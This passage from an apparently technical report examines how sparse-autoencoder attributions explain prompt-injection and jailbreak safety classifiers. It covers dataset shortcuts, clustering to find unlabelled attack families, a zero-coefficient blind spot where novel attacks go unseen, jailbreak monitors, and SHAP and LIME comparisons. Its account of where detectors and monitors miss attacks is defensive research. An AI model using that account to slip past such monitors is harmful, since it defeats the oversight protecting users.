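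*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem. The paper trains a classifier to predict people's professions from data with a known misleading signal. It then deletes the SAE features that best predict that signal and measures accuracy on data in which the signal is not correlated with profession. A similar test for a safety classifier would need equal numbers of harmless and malicious messages under the same system prompt.

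### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to improve results on unseen datasets, six on Llama 3.1 8B and the last one in this table on Gemma 3 27B:

| Remedy | Overall change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from smaller datasets more weight | −1.0 |
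| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The average changes are small, but the changes on some datasets are large. Training against a second classifier raised the BIPIA result by 13 points and lowered the Mosscap result by 9. A company mainly worried about injections in emails and documents might accept that trade-off, but it couldn't count on getting it, because Fomin found that the effects on individual datasets varied a lot.

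The best clue to why the gap is hard to close comes from the removal of 16 directions, which raised detection on LLMail and lowered it on InjecAgent. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions ten times, and the average change was only −0.02 points, so the loss of 1.75 points came from these particular directions. They also accounted for 9.2% of the length of the safety classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset is also evidence of an attack, so removing that information removes some of the evidence too.

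IRM was not among the seven remedies, and its good results in the controlled tests may not hold outside them. In those tests, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the share of each label the same in every source. In a wholly malicious dataset, the best classifier labels everything malicious, so the dataset can't be used to learn which features separate attacks from harmless prompts. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which IRM helped little or not at all when the sources were ordinary text collections. It did better when researchers built the sources to differ in a known bias.

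New data may therefore help an engineer more than another training method would. For Mosscap, that data would be harmless conversations with the same system prompt, and extraction attempts with different system prompts and secrets.

### The same problem in malware detection

Removing one shortcut can lead a classifier to another. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) studied classifiers that examine Windows programs without running them. Many malware authors hide their code by packing it, which means compressing or encrypting it. Ordinary companies also pack software, to make it smaller or protect it from copying, but packed malware is far more common in the datasets. A classifier can therefore learn to detect packing instead of malicious behaviour.

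Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 programs. Each mixture was half packed malware and half benign software, and the share of benign programs that were packed rose from none to all across the six. They found the most important features with TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a classifier. They then worked with security experts to examine where those features occurred in the files.

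In the first mixture, none of the benign programs were packed. The top feature in four of five runs was the byte string "QQSV", a trace of the compiler that had built the programs. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs but in only 339 to 373 of the malicious ones, because packing had hidden it in most of them. When a fifth of the benign programs were packed, pieces of digital certificates replaced "QQSV" as the top features. They still ranked highest when every program was packed and packing could no longer distinguish the two classes. A second type of classifier showed much the same pattern.

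Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, but some of these are debatable. A certificate, for example, identifies a program's publisher, so a security team might reasonably count it as evidence that the program is benign, though the team should know that the classifier depends on it. None of the six mixtures contained unpacked malware, so the study can't show how much of it these classifiers would miss.

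The importance scores also describe the imitation tree, not the classifier itself. In a check on another dataset, a single feature received all the importance in two of three runs, a different feature each time. A classifier with 500 trees and an accuracy above 95% is unlikely to have relied on one feature, so the imitation tree was probably too simple there.

### Testing a suspected shortcut

An engineer can test a suspected shortcut in the same way as a suspected cause of false positives, by editing the prompt to remove it. The correct label stays the same if the cue was only a shortcut, but removing a real sign of attack normally makes the prompt less of an attack.

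*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples, proposes superficial patterns and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier still tends to predict the associated label for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. For the patterns that remain, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A second model checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the program reruns the pattern's code to check that the pattern is gone.

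One example comes from a dataset in which classifiers decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in that dataset, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but a classifier trained on the data may or may not use this association. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, editing confirmed nine for one classifier, BERT, but only six for another, RoBERTa. It confirmed none for classifiers of positive and negative reviews. Like the odds ratio, Fomin's dataset classifier, with its accuracy of 96.6%, shows which shortcuts are possible but not which ones the safety classifier uses.

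In the made-up false positive, the signed contributions already show that the classifier used the "secret password" feature, so the engineer only has to find out what activates it. The engineer could start with two edits. The first keeps Mosscap's system prompt but replaces the extraction attempt with a harmless question. If the feature still contributes +3.0, it responds to the system prompt. The second keeps the extraction attempt but moves it to an assistant with a different kind of secret, such as an unpublished price list. The feature should stay active if it detects attempts to obtain secrets, and fall toward zero if it only recognises Mosscap.

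Even a feature that responds only to the system prompt could be weak evidence of an attack, if people attack assistants that hold passwords more often than others. A contribution of +3.0 multiplies the classifier's estimated odds of an attack by about 20. The engineer can check whether that increase is the right size by using labelled traffic from the company's own assistants to compare how often attacks occur with and without a password in the system prompt.

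## Can signed contributions reveal attack patterns that nobody has labelled?

Signed contributions can help an analyst notice an unlabelled type of attack if the classifier already responds to some of the attack's features. The analyst groups prompts with similar signed contributions, then looks for groups that don't match any known attack. Researchers have found unexpected behaviour in image classifiers this way, but no published study appears to have used signed contributions to find a new family of attacks in live traffic.

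### Three meanings of "new"

An attack can be new to the analyst, to the training data or to the SAE's dictionary of features:

| New to | Made-up example | What contributions can show |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The training data include attacks in calendar invitations, but their only label is "malicious" | A group of prompts with similar contributions |
| The training data | The classifier has learned from attacks in emails, but never from one in a calendar invitation | The same, if the attacks activate features that already have large coefficients |
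| The feature dictionary | The SAE has no feature for the sign that gives the attack away | Nothing directly |

Contributions are most useful for finding attacks that are new only to the analyst. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if they know the concept well and the language model already represents it.

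Attacks missing from the training data are harder to find. If the classifier has learned from emails to treat requests to send data as suspicious, it may recognise the same request in a calendar invitation, and the analyst could then find a group of flagged invitations. But if the attack works in some other way, the features that would identify it may have no weight in the classifier.

### Grouping prompts by the reasons for the verdict

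An analyst can look for unlabelled patterns in six steps:

1. Collect prompts that the classifier flagged, and attacks that it passed but people later confirmed. Keep the two sets apart.
2. List each prompt's signed contributions, and subtract each feature's average contribution on ordinary benign prompts.
3. Scale every list to the same overall size, so that strong and weak cases of one pattern look alike, and run a clustering algorithm.
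4. Compare each cluster with the known attack families and with the sources of the prompts.
5. Read examples from the middle and the edge of each unexplained cluster, and write down what they have in common.
6. Ask people to apply that description to fresh prompts without seeing the scores, and count how many of the matching prompts are attacks.

Clustering activations instead of contributions would give different groups. These made-up activations are for four flagged emails:

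| Email | "Invoices" | "Travel" | "Asks to send data" | "Roleplay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invoice, request to send data | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B: itinerary, request to send data | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C: invoice, roleplay | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D: itinerary, roleplay | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

A clustering algorithm that used activations would group the two invoices, because A and C are 2.1 apart while A and B are 11.3 apart. One that used contributions would group the two requests to send data, because A and B are only 1.1 apart while A and C are 4.2 apart. The groupings differ because the topic features are strongly active but have little effect on the classifier's output.

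The squared distance between two prompts' contributions is:

w_1² (z_1 − z_1′)² + w_2² (z_2 − z_2′)² + …

Here z_1 and z_1′ are the first feature's activations on the two prompts, and w_1 is its coefficient. Clustering contributions is therefore the same as clustering activations after scaling each feature by its coefficient. Because the coefficients are squared, their signs don't affect the clusters. The analyst needs the signs afterwards to see whether the features that define a cluster pushed toward malicious or benign.

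If the classifier gives topic features large coefficients, grouping prompts by their contributions will group them by topic too. Those groups would still describe the classifier correctly, because topic would affect its scores.

The two sets from the first step, flagged prompts and misses, need to be interpreted differently. In live traffic, attacks are so rare that most clusters of flagged prompts may be false positives. Misses may cluster by the benign features that outweighed the signs of an attack. For example, five unrelated attacks could form one cluster because they all came in invoices. That cluster would help an engineer fix the classifier, but it wouldn't be a new attack family. To look for new families among the misses, the analyst can cluster them by their positive contributions alone.

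Some misses have hardly any contributions above the benign average. The analyst should set these aside before the third step, because scaling up their contributions would turn small random differences into apparent patterns. These misses may include several kinds of attack whose only similarity is that the classifier didn't respond to them.

The test on fresh prompts is necessary because many clustering algorithms divide any data into groups, whether or not the groups are meaningful. A cluster can also form around features with low retention, and may then reflect only where the prompts came from.

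### Unexpected strategies in image classifiers

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues clustered explanations to find out how two image classifiers recognised objects. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he relied on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see their faces.

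One classifier was a support vector machine that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising the local patterns in an image, and the other was a deep neural network. They recognised horses almost equally well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the classifier's score for each photograph among its pixels. Like signed contributions, the shares could be positive or negative and added up to the score. They reduced each map of shares to a 20-by-20 grid and linked it to the maps most similar to it. They then used spectral clustering to look for groups of maps with many links to each other and few to the rest. This method calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If several eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is much larger, the number of small ones is an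 estimate of the number of groups.

The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses showed four strategies:

- It detected a horse and rider.
- It detected a source tag, a line of text identifying the picture's origin, in upright photographs.
- It detected hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding.
- It detected the source tag in wide photographs.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and those all came from one online picture library. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

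Clustering the photographs themselves didn't reveal this strategy, because the photographs grouped by scene and colour. This is good evidence that clustering explanations can group inputs by the classifier's reasons when clustering the inputs does not. But one reason can produce several clusters. The tag produced two, probably because it appeared in different places in upright and wide photographs. If an SAE has two similar features for roleplay, one type of jailbreak could likewise split into two clusters.

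The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so the horse example shows that clustering can recover a known problem. Clustering also revealed a problem they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 types of object by eye. The neural network needed square images, so the software filled the space at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in the sky, this usually produced plain blue bands. One cluster contained photographs in which these bands had raised the score for "aeroplane".

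They then tested the explanation by making the images square in five other ways. Each lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise at the edges lowered it most. Adding plain bands of a suitable colour to photographs of other things raised their aeroplane scores. These edits showed that the bands affected the score, which the cluster had only suggested.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found faults in classifiers, not new types of horse or aeroplane. A cluster of prompts is likewise mainly evidence about the safety classifier, so the analyst still has to show that the prompts are attacks and that they work in a similar way.

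Clustering contributions is also less useful when the classifier is linear. The image classifiers were nonlinear, so the same pixels could count for or against "horse" depending on the rest of the picture. A classifier that adds up SAE features uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so any difference between prompts in their contributions was already present in their activations. The coefficients only make some of these differences easier to see and hide others.

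### The zero-coefficient blind spot

A feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing, however strongly it is active. In this made-up example, the classifier passes an attack that contains symbols it never encountered in training:

| Feature | Activation | Highest in ordinary traffic | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unusual symbols" | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Asks to send data" | 0.2 | 0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
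| "Customer service" | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Intercept | | | | −1.0 |
| Logit | | | | −1.1 |

The probability is 0.25. The list of contributions looks like that of an ordinary customer message, although the first feature is at 90 times its highest activation in ordinary traffic.

In logistic regression, each training prompt changes a coefficient in proportion to the feature's activation. If a feature is inactive on every training prompt, the prompts don't move its coefficient from zero, and the usual penalty on large coefficients keeps it there. Fomin's SAE has more features than his benchmark has prompts, and his classifier reads only one token per prompt, so many features were probably active rarely or never. A feature can also have a coefficient near zero because it was equally common in attacks and benign prompts.

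Signed contributions have a serious weakness for finding new attacks. A feature that identifies something absent from the training data is especially likely to have no coefficient, and in that case the contributions will show nothing unusual.

A security team can reduce the problem by also monitoring activations. It records how often and how strongly each feature is active on ordinary traffic at the same layer and token, sets a limit far above the feature's usual range, and reviews prompts that exceed it. If each of the 131,072 features exceeded its limit on one benign prompt in a million, up to 13% of benign prompts would exceed at least one limit, so exceeding a single limit is a poor reason to block a prompt. The team has better reason to investigate when the same feature suddenly exceeds its limit more often across several accounts.

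The SAE error needs monitoring too, because activations can't show a concept for which the SAE has no feature. An unusually large error suggests that the SAE is missing something, which could be a new attack but could also be a rare language or a strange file format. The team should record the size of the whole error, not just its effect on the probe's score, because a large error may have almost no effect on the score if the classifier has never learned to use the missing information.

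All three checks can still miss an attack if the language model does not represent the relevant information at the chosen layer or token, or if it represents the attack as an ordinary request.

### Searching the features directly

A search that uses contributions starts from what the classifier has learned. Peng and colleagues describe a more open search that starts from an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a news headline. The researcher trains an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the headlines), selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

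Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are well suited to finding unknown concepts, although simpler methods have often done better at detecting concepts chosen in advance. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a detector. An SAE helps when the concept is unknown, because it provides a list of candidates. In an earlier study led by Movva, using an SAE this way produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is an author of both papers, so the position paper is partly a case for his own method.

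After an SAE feature suggests a concept, people or a language model can label texts for that concept directly and test whether it predicts the outcome. This test doesn't depend on the feature's activations, so if the feature responded to only half of the surprising headlines, the new labels would correct for the ones it missed.

A security team could apply the same procedure to missed attacks. It would compare the SAE features of confirmed misses with those of harmless prompts in the same format, then describe and test the features that best separate the two. Because this search doesn't use the safety classifier's coefficients, it can find a feature whose coefficient is zero. In the made-up attack above, "unusual symbols" would be an obvious candidate once there were enough similar misses.

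Chance findings are the main danger. At a significance level of 0.001, about 131 of 131,072 features would pass the test even if none were related to attacks. The fresh prompts must therefore come from a later period or another source, and the team should write its description before looking at them.

Another study by Movva and colleagues shows that such a search can find safety problems. It looked for SAE features that predicted which of two AI responses people preferred, in the kind of data that companies use to train chatbots. People often preferred toxic responses, and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. These unwanted patterns were in people's preferences rather than in attacks, but nobody had specified them beforehand.

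Once the team has confirmed a new attack pattern, they know which concept to detect. The best detector may then be a probe trained on raw activations from the new examples, even if an SAE feature led to the discovery.

### Naming what people can't read

In the fifth step of the clustering method, the analyst reads examples. This doesn't help much with automated attacks that add a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request.

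*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks using directions for 1,036 concepts. Language models wrote about two million short stories in matched pairs, with one story expressing a concept and the other its opposite, such as honesty and deception. The direction for a concept is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories. Unlike SAE features, each direction had a name before it was calculated.

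Scherbakov and colleagues compared the activations of three language models just before they answered, with and without the unreadable string. In all three models, the string moved the activations toward concepts such as producing harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a substitute for the intended goal. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest changes was toward fulfilling requests written in code. These concepts could give an analyst a readable clue about the attack before the model writes anything.

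The concept names need careful interpretation. Scherbakov and colleagues chose the concepts for their relevance to AI safety, so the concepts that changed most were likely to have safety-related names whatever the string did. They also warn that a large reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Comparing these changes with those caused by meaningless strings that don't work as attacks would help show which changes are specific to attacks.

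Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they pushed Qwen's activations away from the dangerous concepts, the average score for harmful answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the effect didn't depend on the choice of concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, while random directions hardly changed it. They measured changes in activations and in these scores, not a safety classifier's contributions. To use the concepts in a classifier, an engineer would have to train coefficients for them and would face the zero-coefficient problem again.

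Different jailbreaks may also affect a language model in different ways. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for a small set of changes along SAE directions that makes the model refuse a particular jailbreak. In a Llama model, six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even with 20. An analyst could cluster these sets to find jailbreaks that succeed for similar reasons. These clusters may not match the ones from a safety classifier, because two jailbreaks can affect Llama differently and still raise the classifier's score through the same features.

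### Finding new attacks by their effects

A defender can also find new attacks without explaining any features. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that follows jailbreaks from February to December 2023, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month rose gradually from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

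Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts largely solved this problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on correct labels did no better. However, retraining on its own verdicts didn't help when the first labelled data covered one week instead of a month. The retrained detector then caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% without retraining.

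A detector can't learn to recognize an attack through self-training if it consistently labels that attack benign. For these attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that checks how a prompt affects a language model's answers. It selects prompts that received a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

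They tested both systems on the dataset and on two automated attacks that it didn't include:

| Attacks | Caught by self-trained detector | Caught by monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All jailbreak attempts in the dataset, at 1% false positives | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| AutoDAN attacks that got a harmful answer | 10% | 51% |
| GCG attacks that got a harmful answer | 14% | 79% |

The monitor does much better than the detector on unfamiliar jailbreaks but much worse on familiar ones. Many of the monitor's misses in the dataset were jailbreaks that had failed or carried a harmless request. It also missed jailbreaks written for a single request, because they didn't work with the ten other requests. With the automated attacks, it often failed to separate the nonsensical text from the request. Its false positives included openly harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak, and harmless prompts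 with words such as "wound" or "abuse".

The monitor also caught some of the detector's misses in the main dataset, but there were very few misses. Piet and colleagues report that 57% of them produced harmful answers and that the monitor could detect 75% of those. These percentages and the 0.2% miss rate would fit a total of seven misses, with four producing harmful answers and the monitor catching three of those four.

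The dataset is also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 texts on a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks, so each text appears about 39 times on average, with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate how the texts spread. Real attackers may change their methods faster, which would make self-training less reliable.

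The monitor could work well with signed contributions, because it would find successful jailbreaks that a safety classifier had passed, giving the analyst confirmed misses to cluster. The analyst could then use the contributions to see whether benign features had outweighed the signs of attack or the classifier had barely responded. For indirect injections, the monitor would instead have to check whether the agent did something the user hadn't asked for, because an agent can forward someone's private emails without writing anything harmful.

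## How do signed contributions compare with other attribution methods?

An attribution method divides a model's output among its inputs or internal features. For a classifier that adds up its features, several well-known methods give the same numbers as signed contributions if they measure each feature from the same baseline value. Other methods are used for different questions, such as which words raised the score or why the language model gave a harmful answer.

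### Dividing a score among features

A signed contribution, w_j z_j, compares the feature's activation with a baseline of zero. Calculating it takes one run of the language model, and the multiplications add almost no computation.

SHAP usually measures each feature from its average instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation has three steps:

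1. Start with the classifier's average output, as if nothing were known about the prompt.
2. Reveal the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

The order in which features are added matters if they interact. Suppose a nonlinear classifier scores 0 when "explosives" and "asks for instructions" are both absent, +1 for "explosives" alone, 0 for "asks for instructions" alone and +4 for both. Adding "explosives" changes the score by +1 if it comes first and +4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, +2.5. Adding "asks for instructions" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and +3 if it comes second, so its share is +1.5. The two shares add up to the score of +4.

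Deletion is a simpler method, in which the engineer removes one feature, recalculates the score and records the change. In the same example, deleting "explosives" lowers the score by 4 and deleting "asks for instructions" lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 7, more than the whole score, because both deletions remove the effect of the combination, which is therefore counted twice. Deletion measures how much the score changes without one feature, but it doesn't divide the score among the features unless the classifier simply adds a separate term for each one.

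Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, passing a million at 20 features. For most models, SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

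Integrated gradients avoids testing combinations of features by moving all the features together in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. It measures the output's slope with respect to each feature at many points along that line, then averages the slopes. A feature's attribution is its average slope multiplied by its total change, z_j − baseline_j. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations and usually dozens of gradient calculations.

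Gradient times input needs only one gradient, computed at the actual input. The method can be badly wrong where the output levels off. Suppose a classifier has a logit of +6, of which one feature contributes +5. The probability is 0.998, where the curve is so flat that gradient times input credits the feature with about 0.01 of probability. Without the feature, the probability would fall to 0.73. The engineer can avoid this problem by explaining the logit instead of the probability.

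### One formula for a linear classifier

For a classifier that adds up its features, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

share of feature j = w_j (z_j − baseline_j)

In SHAP, revealing feature j replaces its average activation with its actual one. If the features are independent, this changes the expected logit by w_j (z_j − average_j) whatever the order, so averaging over orders gives the same value. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the full proof. Integrated gradients multiplies z_j − baseline_j by the average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope is w_j everywhere on that line, so the result is w_j (z_j − baseline_j). With a baseline of zero, this is the ordinary signed contribution, w_j z_j. Gradient times input gives the same value because it multiplies z_j by the slope at the input, which is also w_j.

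SHAP shares are measured against a baseline of average activation, so they add up to the logit only if the starting value is the average logit. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models uses the intercept as the starting value, which is correct only if the contributions at average activation add up to zero.

The formula also changes if SHAP accounts for features that tend to occur together. Suppose "roleplay" has a coefficient of +2 and "uncensored persona" has a coefficient of 0, and both are active at 1 on half of prompts and inactive on the other half. On a prompt where both are active, the formula for independent features gives +1 to "roleplay" and nothing to "uncensored persona". The version for dependent features gives each +0.5, because learning that either is active reveals that the other is too. An engineer repairing the classifier should use the first version, since the second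 gives credit to a feature that the classifier ignores.

### When the usual benign evidence is missing

The choice of baseline matters most for absent features. In this made-up example, a shop's assistant receives a message without the usual customer service wording:

| Part of the sum | Coefficient | Average activation | Activation now | Signed contribution | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Customer service" | −2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +1.6 |
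| "Asks for instructions" | +1.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Starting value | | | | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Logit | | | | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The signed contribution of "customer service" is 0 because the feature is inactive. SHAP gives it −2 × (0 − 0.8) = +1.6, because the feature lowers the logit by 1.6 on average but didn't lower it for this input. SHAP's rule that missing features get zero attribution doesn't apply, since an activation of zero is a known value.

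Both columns are correct. The signed contributions show that only the request for instructions pushed the score up. The SHAP column shows that the message scored higher than usual partly because it lacked benign evidence. Arp and colleagues' Android detector didn't show its users when such evidence was missing.

However, a reader could mistake +1.6 for something suspicious in the message. The number also depends on which prompts the engineer averages over. If "customer service" has an average activation of only 0.1 on attacks, using attacks as the baseline would reduce its share to +0.2. The report should therefore state which prompts supplied the averages. In the review of false positives, subtracting each feature's average contribution on benign prompts gives exactly the SHAP values for a benign baseline.

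SHAP also produces longer lists of features. Only active features can have a signed contribution, but SHAP with an average baseline also gives a share to every inactive feature that has a nonzero coefficient and is sometimes active on other inputs. An engineer could list the active features individually and show the inactive ones as a total, naming the few largest.

### Finding the words that raised the score

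SAE features can't show which words activated them, but LIME can measure the effect of words directly:

1. Make many copies of the prompt, each with a different random selection of words removed.
2. Run the language model and the classifier on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from the words present. Its coefficients are the words' shares.

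In LIME, a positive share means that the score tends to be higher when the word is present than in the baseline, which is the text without the word. LIME explains the whole chain from text to score, including the language model, and it works without access to the model's activations.

Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, so the shares may not add up to the score. Their Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with weights that produce Shapley values. Both methods can mislead on text because they score prompts with words removed. Removing "not" from "do not forward the passwords" reverses the instruction, and many random deletions leave text that no user would write. The classifier's scores on such fragments may poorly predict its behaviour on real prompts.

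Explaining a decision by running the classifier on altered copies of the input takes much more computation than using signed contributions. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, put the number of copies at 1,000 or more for one input. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, 1,000 runs take 50 seconds, which is acceptable for reviewing a few errors but not for live traffic.

Wang and Jia study classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of a prompt's words. With 1,000 subsets per vote, LIME would need a million runs. Their method instead reuses the votes the classifier has already counted. A word's score is the share of subsets containing it that voted for the final verdict, divided by the number of words in the prompt. The scores add up to the winning vote share. They are never negative, but a word with a below-average score counted against the verdict.

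They also warn that an attacker may be able to change a prompt in a way that changes the verdict but not the explanation. LIME and standard Shapley methods offer no guarantee against this. For a linear classifier, the complete list of contributions adds up to the logit, so the list must change if the logit does. A display of only the top ten features could stay the same, which is another reason to include the total of all the others.

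### Faithful to the probe or to the language model?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determines the model's output. A signed contribution is faithful to a linear probe by construction, because setting the feature to zero subtracts exactly that contribution from the probe's logit. However, as with Fomin's classifier and Llama, this doesn't show that the feature affects what the language model writes.

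Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions for a probe predict effects on the language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two classifiers to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. A logistic regression labelled 76.1% of sentences correctly, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features labelled 73.5% correctly.

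They then changed individual features in GPT-2, either by setting a feature's activation to zero or by adding to it (steering), and measured how this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. To avoid counting the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect, they compared each result with a run that passed the activations through the SAE without changing any features.

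SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave identical results on the logistic regression, as the formula requires, so their agreement is only meaningful on the neural network. There, the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

The agreement with GPT-2's behaviour was much weaker. This table shows rank correlations between the attributions and the effects of steering, for all 116 features:

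| Probe and method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression, coefficients alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

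Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that the methods have found the features that the language model, GPT-2, relies on. This is a fair conclusion, because the methods all explain the same probe from the same baseline and so can agree perfectly while missing those features.

The results on direction are harder to interpret. Before comparing SHAP with steering, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP value over 2,000 sentences. For the logistic regression, this average equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between its mean activation on those sentences and its mean activation on 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero, and its sign is largely due to chance. This makes a correlation near zero unsurprising. The coefficients did better,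 probably because steering always increased the activation, and a coefficient's sign shows which way an increase pushes the probe.

SHAP values for single sentences are a better test of direction. For 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values and with the averages. Looking only at active features, they found these correlations:

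| Probe | Size, own values | Size, averages | Direction, own values | Direction, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

A sentence's own values predicted direction better than the averages did, which supports explaining each prompt separately. But the problem with the averages made them easy to beat, and correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are weak. The averages predicted size at least as well as the sentence's own values. The sentence's own values had seemed much better at predicting size when the comparison included inactive features, but only because setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect.

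### Inserted and deleted evidence

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 pairs of sentences in which they knew what had changed the sentiment. In some pairs, they added a short clause with a positive or negative word to a neutral sentence. In the others, they deleted the only such word from a review. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the measurement worked, but not reliably.

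Xie and Al-Moubayed then checked whether SHAP could identify the features whose activations had changed. Its AUC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP's baseline may also be responsible, because if the deleted word's features are inactive in the edited sentence, SHAP can give them no more than the coefficient times a small average activation. Their signed contributions would be exactly zero.

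Even the result for insertions may make SHAP look better than it is. The average SHAP values, which are the same for every sentence, also had an AUC of 0.792. The inserted clause always had the same form and came at the end, where the probe reads the activations, so mostly the same features may have changed in every pair. A fixed list of features would then find them.

The result on deletions is a reason not to look for missing evidence in a single list of contributions. If a harmless version of the prompt exists, an engineer can calculate the contributions for both prompts and subtract the harmless version's from the original's. A feature with a coefficient of −1.5 and a value of 2.0 in the harmless version but 0 in the original then shows a change of +3.0.

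The study covers only one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task, and two words are a narrow measure of sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the steering strength by its effect on a different measure, a probe at layer 11. When they repeated the steering test with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations was significant after correction. The study is good evidence that an explanation of a probe needs a separate test before anyone applies it to the language model, but its correlations may not carry over to larger models or to safety classifiers.

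### Tracing a language model's answer to its features

Two OpenAI researchers used attribution to explain the language model itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to find the SAE features, which they call latents, that cause a model to give bad answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample a bad answer and an acceptable one to the same prompt.
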